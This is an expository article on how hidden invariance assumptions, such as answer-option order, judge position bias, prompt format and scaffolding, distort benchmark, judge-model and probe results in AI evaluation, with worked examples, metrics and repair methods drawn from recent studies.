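# Hidden invariance assumptions in AI alignment tools and the errors they cause

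## What an invariance assumption is

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems before people rely on them, and much of this testing is automated. A program asks a language model (a system that produces text in reply to text) a fixed set of questions and turns the replies into a number. An invariance assumption is the assumption that some detail of this procedure does not affect the number, such as the order of the answer options, the length of a reply, or the part of the network where an instrument takes its reading. Many such assumptions are correct. When one is false, the tool still returns a number, and users cannot detect the error from the number alone.

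The simplest example is the order of options in a multiple-choice test. MMLU is a widely used collection of nearly 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave it to llama-30B, an open model from Meta, which answered 53.1% of the questions correctly. When they moved every correct answer to position A, the score rose to 68.2%, and when they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%. The model favoured some letters over others. On a sample in which each letter was correct equally often, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. No real exam puts every answer at A, so the 27-point range is an extreme. But the 53.1% still depends on how the options were arranged, although leaderboards report it as a fact about llama-30B alone.

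### Benchmarks, judge models, reward models and probes

A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, describes benchmarks as a common measurement instrument for which consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the skill behind a score, such as mathematical reasoning, cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. Psychologists met this problem long ago in testing personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows their term "construct validity", which a test has if it measures what it is meant to measure.

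When a question has too many acceptable answers for an answer key, evaluators use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, uses judge models for open-ended questions because older methods, which count shared words, fail when a reply uses a synonym or an abbreviation. It uses two judges on almost every such dataset to limit the bias of either judge.

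A reward model also gives each reply a number, but it learns to do so from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred reply higher. They then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs, so a false assumption does more harm here than in a benchmark. If longer replies score higher regardless of content, a model trained on those scores learns to write longer replies.

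A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. The network computes them in successive steps called layers. Each layer has its own activations, so whoever builds a probe has to choose a layer.

### Transformation, invariance, equivariance and orbit

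A transformation is a defined change to an input, a setting or a tool. Swapping two answer options is one, and so is moving a probe from one layer to another. Write x for the original, g for the change, gx for the changed version and f for whatever produces the result. The result is invariant under g if

f(gx) = f(x).

Mathematicians usually require this for every transformation in a set G and every x. The orbit of x is the set of all versions of x that the transformations in G can produce. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, use these definitions to build statistical tests of whether data have a given symmetry.

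For the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" with four answer options, suppose g moves the top option to the bottom and every other option up one place. Applying g four times restores the original order, so the orbit has four members.

| Version | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | A |
| gx | Venus | Earth | Mars | Mercury | D |
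| g²x | Earth | Mars | Mercury | Venus | C |
| g³x | Mars | Mercury | Venus | Earth | B |

The correct planet is the same in every row, so it is invariant. The correct letter changes in a way that g fully determines, which is called equivariance. As a formula, this is f(gx) = g·f(x), where the g on the right acts on letters and turns A into D, B into A, and so on.

Confusing the two properties can cause large errors. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) gave a small open model 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. It scored 91.8% with the answer options in their original order. They then asked each question with the options in 16 different orders, translated each chosen letter back to the option it stood for, and took a majority vote, which scored 94.6%. Without the translation, the vote scored 24.4%, about what blind guessing would give.

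The four rotations form a mathematical group. One of them leaves the order unchanged, each can be undone by one of the four, and applying any two in succession gives the same result as applying one of the four. The orbit is therefore the same whichever version one starts from, and so is an average taken over it. Four options have 24 possible orders, but Zheng and colleagues used only the rotations because these already put every option at every letter once, with a sixth as many orders to test.

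### Why paraphrase is harder

Rewording a question differs from this sort of change in two ways, although evaluators often treat them alike. The instruction "say this in other words" does not define a transformation until somebody specifies which words. A paraphrase also usually has no inverse, because two different questions may end up with the same rewording, and paraphrasing a second time seldom restores the original.

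Sameness of meaning is itself imprecise. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition of paraphrase is universally accepted: some scholars require the same meaning, others a similar one, and one definition includes rewriting difficult sentences as simple ones. Small differences can also add up. In an example from *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020), "accusation" is a near-synonym of "charge", and "charge" is a near-synonym of "cost", but an accusation is not a cost. A chain of harmless rewordings can therefore change a question's meaning, so rewordings do not fall into clean classes of equivalent questions as the rotations do.

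An invariance can still be stated precisely without a group. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, fix a mapping Φ that turns a question x into a paraphrase Φ(x), and require a model to give the same distribution of answers to both. This condition does not guarantee that Φ preserves the question's meaning. Tahmasebi and Weber could check this in one setting by having a language model reword descriptions of networks of numbered points and then comparing the networks. The rewording preserved the network in 88% of cases with 12 points and 67% with 24. In the remaining third of the 24-point cases, a changed answer is not a fault in the model under test. Most questions cannot be checked this way, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

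Reordering a question's answer options may change its difficulty, even when the options themselves stay the same. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found that more than 95% of MMLU presents its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guides to writing exams recommend this because a jumbled list may be an unnecessary obstacle for weaker students. Shuffling such a list doesn't change the correct answer, but it may make the question a little harder.

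### Three claims in one sentence

"The order of the options doesn't matter" can mean three things. It can be a claim about the target of the measurement, that the property being measured ought not to depend on the order. It can be a claim about behaviour, that the model chooses the same option in every order. Or it can be a claim about the reading, that the tool returns the same score in every order. The first is a judgement about what the test is for, which no experiment on a model can settle, while the other two are matters of fact.

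Gupta and colleagues defend the claim about the target by comparing models with people. A true expert should get the same score on two versions of a test that differ only in the order of the answers. Human scores fluctuate with mental and physical condition, but this doesn't apply to models. *Position* (2026) takes a similar view of prompt wording, prompt length, misleading cues and irrelevant facts about the user. For facts about the user, the claim depends on which ones count as irrelevant. For example, a question about the dose of a medicine should get a different answer when the patient is a child.

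With llama-30B the claim about the target holds and the other two fail. Behaviour can also change while the reading stays the same. If reversing the options in a test of 1,000 questions turns 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the score is unchanged even though a fifth of the results are different. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports a similar real case. Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering and rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. The model's choice still changed on about 53% of them, nearly as it had without the reasoning instruction. But its accuracy became almost the same at all four letters (the standard deviation across positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points), so an evaluator who looked only at that summary would have concluded that the model's sensitivity to option order was nearly gone.

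The opposite happens when the fault lies in the scoring, and the mark for a correct choice depends on how the model expresses it. In early runs of *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues noticed that models were losing marks for correct answers written in an unexpected format. They rebuilt the grader to accept the option's letter, its text, or both.

Some changes to the input also change the correct answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) studied models that take several images at once, and had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset because they referred to an image by its position. If a question asks about the second image, reordering the images changes the right answer. A model that answered correctly before the reordering must now change its answer to keep its score, so its score is invariant only if its behaviour is not. Reordering text can cause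 a similar problem, since the option "all of the above" means nothing at the top of a list.

An invariant reading can still be wrong. Tahmasebi and Weber asked models whether small networks contained a closed loop, and every model was biased towards "yes" on networks that had none, however the description was written. In a single attempt, models answered "yes" on 48% of these networks. Taking a vote over many rewritings raised this to 62%, because voting amplifies an error that most versions share.

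### How the assumption gets in

People rarely assume an invariance deliberately. Let S(m, c) be the score of model m under settings c, where c includes the option order, the prompt template and everything else the evaluator had to choose. The evaluator picks one c, runs the test, and publishes the result as S(m). Dropping c is harmless only if the score would have been the same under the other settings the evaluator could reasonably have chosen, so an evaluator who drops it implicitly assumes this invariance.

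Fixing settings such as option order makes results easier to compare. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, keeps each benchmark's own option order for this reason and calls this the standard protocol. But if every laboratory uses the same order, any dependence on it stays hidden until someone varies the order. Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that none was invariant to order. Even the most stable model changed its answer in 13.4% of trials. They note that outside the laboratory, software such as a search system sets the order of the material, and the user has no control over it.

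Prompt templates and probe layers enter the same way. A researcher may reuse a template because an earlier paper used it, or choose the layer where a probe did best on its training examples, and then report on "the model" or "the truth probe" without qualification. Systems that act over many steps add more settings, such as the design of the scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. The official evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) lists scaffold design among the special problems of testing these systems, which it leaves to other guidance.

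### What goes wrong in the number

The simplest result is a shifted average, where the score is too high or too low by an amount that more questions of the same kind will not reduce. Llama-30B's 15-point gain when every correct answer is at A is an example. The drops that Gupta and colleagues report measure instability instead. Their figure for Llama-3-70B-Instruct falls from 80.3 to 75.3 after shuffling, but the lower number counts only questions answered correctly in both the original and a shuffled version. It can never exceed the original score, and it would fall even if the model did equally well on each version taken alone.

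Instability across settings can also appear as extra noise. Warner and colleagues ran a small medical benchmark, M-ARC, three times with Grok 4, shuffling the options in two of the runs, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the test with the order fixed, the difference shrank to 0.02. An evaluator who had only the fixed-order runs would have thought the result several times more precise than it was. For GPT-5.1, the difference fell only from 0.05 to 0.03, so much of its variation was ordinary randomness in the model's output. These figures are inexact because they come from a few runs on a small benchmark, but without the fixed-order runs, the effect of shuffling couldn't be separated from that randomness.

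A shift in scores can reverse the ranking of two models only if it affects them differently, because an equal shift leaves the gap between them unchanged. Zheng and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo led llama-30B by 67.2% to 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order. When every correct answer was moved to A, llama-30B led by 68.2% to 65.3%. Less contrived reorderings may not reverse rankings. *On the Limits of Scale* tests 11 reorderings of the options in six cases where a smaller model had beaten a larger one on visual questions. The size of the lead changed, but the smaller model stayed ahead every time.

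The worst case is a reading with the wrong sign, which can arise wherever the answer has only two values. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of two-option questions right, and an evaluator reverses the options but forgets to update the answer key. If the model keeps choosing the same content, its score becomes 10%, which carries the same information with the sign reversed. A truth probe can fail in the same way if high values go with true statements in its training setting but with false statements where it is later used. More data will not help, because the wrong reading is as consistent as a correct one. A safety monitor built on this probe would pass the statements it was meant to catch.

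## The order of answer options and of answers shown to a judge

### From prompt to letter to score

To score a model on a multiple-choice test, a program prompts it with each question and its lettered options and asks for a letter. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program either takes the letter the model writes or picks the option letter with the highest probability. The score is the share of questions where that letter matches the answer key.

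Order enters when the program assigns options to letters. It can change the outcome because the model's probability for "A" depends partly on how well the option beside A answers the question, and partly on how readily the model produces an A whatever stands beside it. In a simplified formula, s(o) is the strength of the model's preference for the content of option o, and b(ℓ) is its standing preference for the letter ℓ. The model picks the letter with the highest value of

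s(option at ℓ) + b(ℓ).

Suppose the letter preference b is one unit higher for A than for D, the correct option is at D, and its nearest rival is at A. The model still answers correctly if the correct option leads by three units on content, but it chooses the rival if the lead is only half a unit. In that second case, swapping the two options would make the answer right. A letter preference therefore changes the answer only on close questions, and its effect on a score depends on how many close questions the test contains.

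Early studies found a large effect and then looked for its source. Zheng and colleagues separated models' preference for particular option letters from their preference for particular positions in the list. The letter preference was the stronger and more consistent cause, while the position preference varied with the model and the task. Removing the letters reduced the imbalance but usually lowered accuracy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in a 2024 study that Hanna and Feng summarise, also found that performance changes substantially when the options are reordered.

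### Flip rate and RStd

One of Hanna and Feng's two measures of order sensitivity is the flip rate. They ask each question once in every rotation of its options, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the same option every time.

Zheng and colleagues introduced RStd, which compares letters instead of individual questions. Recall at A is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the correct option is at A, and likewise for B, C and D. RStd is the standard deviation of the four recalls. When the correct option is rotated through all four letters, the recalls cover the same questions.

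RStd can differ widely between cases with the same flip rate. Suppose a model answers eight questions in four rotations each. It gets four right every time, the fifth only when the correct option is at A, the sixth only at B, the seventh only at C and the eighth only at D. Recall is then five out of eight at every letter, so RStd is 0, although the model's choice changes on half the questions. If it instead gets each of the last four right only when the correct option is at A, the flip rate is still 50% and the average accuracy is still 62.5%, but recall is 100% at A and 50% elsewhere, and RStd is about 22 points.

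| | Recall at A | B | C | D | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in different directions | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 0 |
| Flips all towards A | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 22 |

RStd detects a preference that many questions share but misses preferences that cancel out across questions. The flip rate detects both but doesn't show the direction of the preference. It also counts switches from one wrong option to another, which don't affect accuracy. It grows with the number of orders tried, because one differing answer among four is enough to count as a flip. A flip rate of 20% over four rotations therefore doesn't mean that one reordering would change 20% of the answers.

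### Four models on two benchmarks

Hanna and Feng tested two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and all 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge. They tried three prompting strategies. The first asked for a letter directly, and the second told the model to reason before answering. In the third, the model answered in its own words without seeing the options, then picked the option closest to that answer in a second request.

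The table gives accuracy, flip rate and RStd on MMLU, in that order. Accuracy and flip rate are percentages, and RStd is in percentage points.

| Model | Letter only | Reasoning first | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 / 20.3 / 2.02 | 89.1 / 13.1 / 0.61 | 81.6 / 12.6 / 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 / 22.5 / 0.42 | 86.8 / 21.3 / 0.68 | 83.1 / 16.5 / 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 / 31.2 / 2.29 | 75.3 / 33.8 / 3.59 | 68.5 / 31.8 / 3.22 |
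| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 / 54.7 / 5.56 | 65.6 / 53.3 / 0.81 | 59.4 / 49.4 / 8.81 |

With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B comes close to the worked example. Its RStd fell sharply, while the change in its flip rate was too small to tell from zero. A fixed letter preference cannot produce this pattern, because it would pull the flips towards the same letters and leave recall uneven. More likely, a reordered prompt starts the model on a different line of reasoning, which sometimes ends at another option without favouring any letter, though the experiment does not isolate this cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same combination when asked for only a letter, without reasoning. It had the most even recall of the four models but still changed its choice on 22.5% of the questions.

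For GPT-4.1 mini, the two-stage strategy reduced the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% and RStd from 2.0 to 0.45. Accuracy did not change measurably (−0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +1.8). Because the model writes its free-text answer before any options appear, Hanna and Feng reused that answer and repeated only the matching step for each rotation. This is reasonable, but it means the flip rate does not capture any randomness in how the model writes the free-text answer.

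The improvement did not carry over to other cases. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate was 6.1% with direct questions and 5.9% with two stages. Llama's rose from 30.0% to 36.3%, but part of that change may be due to the different hosting route Hanna and Feng used for its two-stage runs. (The comparison of Llama with and without reasoning does not have this problem.) Qwen lost 5.8 points of accuracy on MMLU and 5.4 on ARC-Challenge.

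Every model flipped less often on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU when asked directly, with ARC-Challenge rates from 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30.0% for Llama. Every model also scored higher on ARC-Challenge. We would expect this pattern if order mainly decides close questions. Because flip rates depend on the test, a rate measured on one test can't be carried over to a harder one.

A method can be perfectly stable under reordering and still be inaccurate. In one variant, Hanna and Feng replaced the second request with a program that matched the free-text answer to the most similar option. Nothing in this procedure depends on order, so the flip rate and RStd were both 0. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell to 46.7%. Its free-text answers were often worded unlike any of the options, and the program could not score 155 of the 1,140 questions. When the model saw the options before writing out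 its answer, accuracy with the same matching program was 83.4%, but the flip rate rose to 16.9%.

These flip rates may somewhat overstate order sensitivity. Hanna and Feng set the models to choose the most likely text every time, but commercial services do not guarantee the same reply to the same request. They repeated requests to check for this variation on only 100 questions per benchmark, and they did not subtract the changes that repetition alone would cause from the published rates.

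### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to ask each question in all four rotations and take a majority vote, so that each option appears once under the favoured letter. The result can still change if the evaluator starts from an order outside these four. Hanna and Feng found that voting raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 for Llama. Voting combined with reasoning helped Llama more, raising its accuracy from 65.6% to 70.7%. Voting requires four requests per question, and with reasoning each request also produces much more text.

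PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids most of this extra computation by estimating the letter preference b and subtracting it. It first rotates the options in a small sample of questions. Each option appears once at each letter over the four rotations, so averaging the model's log probabilities makes the content terms equal across letters. The remaining differences between letters are the estimate of b. The model then answers each of the other questions once, and PriDe subtracts the estimate from the log probabilities, which is equivalent to dividing the probabilities by the model's prior probability for each letter.

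For example, suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and D. On one question the model gives 45% to A, 35% to D, and 10% each to B and C. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.125 for A, 1.75 for D, and 0.5 for B and C, so the corrected answer is D.

PriDe needs no answer key and adds almost no computation, but it does need the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, which not every commercial service supplies in full. Hanna and Feng lacked full access to them, so they combined rotations by voting instead of averaging probabilities. PriDe also subtracts the same average preference from every question. This can correct a model that leans towards A, but it does little when answers flip in all directions, as Llama's do when it reasons.

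Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues published in 2024, makes a language model produce the same output for every order of the options. In an ordinary model, order can affect the output because each word of the input has a position number and can draw information only from the words before it. Set-Based Prompting changes both the position numbers and the rule about which words can draw on which. Hanna and Feng report that accuracy usually stays within the range that ordinary reordering produces. Because the method requires changes inside the model, an evaluator cannot use it on a model available only through a commercial interface.

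A fourth repair is to score each option alone. The model receives the question with one proposed answer and scores it from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option is chosen. This takes one request per option, and the result cannot depend on the options' order. In Hanna and Feng's tests, it was more accurate than asking directly in only three of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Ties were part of the problem. About nine in ten of Llama's scores were multiples of 10, and two or more options shared the top score on 26.7% of MMLU questions. Llama's accuracy could have ranged from 47.0% to 68.3% depending on how an evaluator broke those ties, so the result now depended on an arbitrary choice about ties instead of one about option order.

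### "All of the above"

Scoring each option separately also fails on questions where one option refers to the others. The method assumes that an option's correctness does not depend on the other options, but a model cannot judge "all of the above" without seeing them. Hanna and Feng found 78 MMLU questions in their sample with an option of this kind. On those questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.3% of the time when it saw all the options together and 60.3% when it saw them one at a time. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 53.8%.

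Rotation can also move such an option to the top of the list, and a model that then changes its answer may be reading the question correctly. This cannot explain most of the flips in the experiment. GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 231 MMLU questions and Llama on 624. Even if both models had flipped on all 78 such questions for this reason, those would make up about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's flips and an eighth of Llama's. An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving these questions out of the rotation or by keeping the option that refers to the others in last place.

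The same questions produced a false sign of position bias. A model that sees one option at a time has no positions to prefer, yet RStd for GPT-4.1 mini under this method was 3.2 points, compared with 2.0 with ordinary prompts. Hanna and Feng had calculated it from MMLU's original order, without rotation. In that order, the correct answer was at D in 37 of the 41 questions where it was an "all of the above" type of option. Recall at D was 77.4%, and it rose to 82.6% when they removed those questions. RStd from a single order compares different questions at different letters, so part of it can reflect which questions have their answer at which letter.

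### Two answers shown to a judge

Asking a judge model to compare two answers is a multiple-choice question with two options. The prompt contains a user's request and two answers, labelled A and B, and the judge replies with the letter of the better one. An unbiased judge's choice of letter is equivariant, meaning that it changes when the answers swap places.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (not the Zheng group behind the multiple-choice study) found in 2023 that a judge's verdict often depends on the order of the answers, while building MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with chat assistants. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the order of the answers can change how a judge ranks the models that wrote them. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes second on 20% of pairs and is fair on the rest. If two models are equally good, the one whose answers always come second wins 60% of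 the comparisons. Randomising the order removes this advantage from the average without requiring extra comparisons, but individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before.

Small judges are still very sensitive to order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which reasoned briefly before its verdict. Swapping the answers changed 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts on 534 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, depending on the judge, and 17.2% to 37.9% on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. Measured sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen3-8B, for instance, flipped on 37.3% of the JudgeBench pairs but 17.3% of the MT-Bench pairs.

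Shaik and colleagues also tested whether the judges' verdicts varied when the order stayed the same. They sent 100 pairs a second time in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so all of these changes were due to order. Commercial models are less repeatable, so tests on them need to separate the effect of order from variation between repeated runs.

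### Subtracting the changes that repetition causes

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measures this separation for 15 judges. Seven are language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, that write a short explanation and then a verdict. The other eight are typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose, and they are much cheaper to run.

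For the position test, Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions from CALM, an earlier collection of tests for biased judging. The questions range from programming to role play, and each has one answer labelled better and one labelled worse. In CALM's published data, the better answer always comes first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the better one came first in half the cases. They sent each prompt twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped. In the prompt, they told every judge to ignore the order.

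The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the identical prompt again. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same after the swap. The excess is

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR,

the share of verdicts that change after a swap, minus the share that change on mere repetition. Claude Haiku 5.5 shows why the subtraction matters. Swapping the answers changed 15% of its verdicts, but repeating the prompt changed about 9%, which leaves an excess of 6 points.

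The excess can understate the effect of order but not overstate it, provided that chance changes verdicts as often after a swap as on repetition. With only two possible verdicts, a random change can undo a change that the swap caused. If order alone would change 20% of a judge's verdicts and chance independently changes 10%, then 26% change after the swap, and the excess is 16 points rather than the true 20. If a judge never contradicts itself on repetition, the excess equals the true effect.

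Even a small excess can be statistically significant when a judge is very consistent, so Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 points. If the interval includes 5, they call the result unclear. The 5-point margin is a judgement about what size of error matters, and they repeat the count with margins of 2 and 10 points.

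### Position bias in the judges of 2026

| Judge | Kind | Excess (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | language model, 2024 | 37 | 32 to 42 |
| GPT-4o | language model, 2024 | 21 | 17 to 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language model, 2026 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | language model, 2026 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | language model, 2026 | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | language model, 2026 | 6 | 2 to 10 |
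| Claude Haiku 5.5 | language model, 2026 | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Jev 1.13 | probabilities only | 8 | 6 to 11 |
| Perplexity Decider | probabilities only | 8 | 5 to 10 |
| D1 | probabilities only | 12 | 9 to 16 |
| Clef | probabilities only | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Solar Decide | probabilities only | 15 | 11 to 20 |
| Kev 4B | probabilities only | 19 | 15 to 23 |
| Clef Flash | probabilities only | 19 | 16 to 23 |
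| Tev1 4B | probabilities only | 24 | 20 to 29 |

The five 2026 language models in this test show much less position bias than the 2024 models. None of the five meets the condition for bias, and their largest excess is 6 points, compared with 21 and 37 for the 2024 models. But the intervals for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 include the 5-point margin, so the data do not rule out a bias of that size in these three models.

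All eight typed decision models meet the condition. All eight still meet it with a margin of 2 points, and five meet it with a margin of 10. Five of the eight favour the second answer and three favour the first, while both language models of 2024 favoured the first. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that judges generally favour the same position.

It is less clear why the typed decision models are more biased. Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with it. Swapping the answers changed 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of Qwen's. But Clef never changed its verdict when the same comparison was repeated, while Qwen did so about 9% of the time. Swapping therefore changed more verdicts than repetition did by 14 percentage points for Clef and 6 for Qwen. Correcting for random changes that cancel out changes caused by order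 raises Qwen's figure only to about 7, if chance and order act independently. On this evidence, Clef's verdicts depend more on order than Qwen's, although a user who only swapped the answers would see about as many changes from either model.

Lukassen and colleagues list several possible causes, which their design cannot separate: the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the way the verdict is read from the model, and the absence of an explanation. The absence of an explanation cannot be the only factor, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o explained their verdicts and were strongly biased, as were the small judges of Shaik and colleagues, which also wrote out some reasoning.

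### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second summary

A second study from 2026 found a very strong position effect in a recent language model. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, built a statistical model that estimates a judge's position bias together with the quality of the answers. It resembles the formula for letter preferences above. Let θ be the judge's preference for one answer over the other on content, and β its preference for whatever comes first. The log-odds of choosing that answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) are

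2θ + 2β when it comes first, and 2θ − 2β when it comes second.

Adding the two and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting them and dividing by four gives β. With only one order, the evaluator learns only θ + β and cannot tell whether the judge favors the answer or its position. In practice the judges return only letters, not probabilities, so BayesJudge estimates β from many swapped pairs.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to pairs of machine-written summaries of the same news article. They estimated β at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favours the summary shown second. For two equally good summaries, and leaving ties aside, the odds that the judge picks the second are about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1, respectively.

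The raw verdicts are consistent with the estimate. Leaving out ties and pairs with matching verdicts, Zhang and colleagues counted 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent. It chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and the summary shown first in both orders on only one. The study reports no control in which the judge gets the same order twice, so it has no equivalent of the excess. But random variation would make the judge choose the first summary twice about as often as the second summary twice, so it cannot explain a ratio of 794 to 1. It could explain much more of the inconsistency of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which the corresponding counts are 68 and 38.

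This is compatible with the near-absence of position bias in the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, because the two tests differ in almost every way. Lukassen and colleagues gave their judges six criteria, told them to ignore the order and asked for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, allowed ties and gave no warning about order. Their task may also include more pairs of similar quality, since the summaries come from 16 systems working on the same articles and human raters scored the two summaries equal in 15% of their judgements. Lukassen and colleagues note that a prompt asking only for a verdict might change the biases they found. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 on both tasks with both prompts would show which of these differences matters.

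Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the four models in Hanna and Feng's multiple-choice experiment, where it had the most even recall when asked for a letter only. Its RStd of 0.42 on MMLU alone gave no reason to expect a strong preference for the second of two summaries. Position effects depend on the model, the task and the prompt, so evaluators have to measure them on the comparisons they intend to make. Even related models can favour opposite positions. GPT-4o favoured the first answer in the test by Lukassen and colleagues, while GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here.

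### Asking in both orders

The standard repair for judges is to ask in both orders. With a typed decision model, the evaluator averages the two probabilities for each answer. Each answer has then stood once in each place, so the combined verdict cannot depend on which came first. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. It doubles the cost, but the typical 2026 language model in their study costs 37 times as much as the typical typed decision model, so even two requests to the latter remain far cheaper than one to the former. (A reward model that scores each reply separately has no order of answers to correct for.)

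If a judge that returns only a letter chooses a different answer when the order is swapped, it has chosen each answer once, and the evaluator can only record a tie or ask another judge. The judge was right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy on such pairs is 50% whatever its ability. On the pairs where the small judges tested by Shaik and colleagues chose the same answer in both orders, they agreed with the reference verdict 60% to 69% of the time. Asking in both orders shows which verdicts deserve less trust, but it adds no information about which answer is better when the verdict changes.

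Evaluators could save money by having a judge compare answers in both orders only where a flip is likely. If the judge returns probabilities, its confidence helps identify these cases. In a study of Jev by Li and colleagues, which Lukassen and colleagues cite, reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3 of the 1,293 given with at least 90%. Close multiple-choice questions show the same pattern.

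For judges that return text, Shaik and colleagues trained a probe on the activations just before the first verdict to predict whether swapping the answers would change it. On JudgeBench, the probe scored a random pair whose verdict changed above a random pair whose verdict stayed the same 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge (guessing would give 50%). It predicted changes better than the judge's stated confidence, the letter probabilities, the answer lengths and the first verdict combined. The probe also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. However, it requires access to the model's activations, and Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many second requests it would save.

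## The form of the question and the software around the model

Reordering the options leaves the text of a question intact, but evaluators also make larger changes. They ask the question without options, mark the reply by a different rule, or put the model inside a scaffold that rewrites the question before the model answers it. Developers tend to publish a safety score as a property of the model, usually after testing it with single direct prompts. Readers then apply the score to products that work differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much these scores change with the question format, marking rule and scaffold.

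### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) on four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ contains questions about short passages in which a stereotype suggests an answer, and often the right reply is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user with stated opinions asks for the model's view, and the model scores if it doesn't simply agree. The fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, and a model should refuse only the harmful ones.

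Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, one copy of the model drafts an answer, a second copy criticises it, and the first may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

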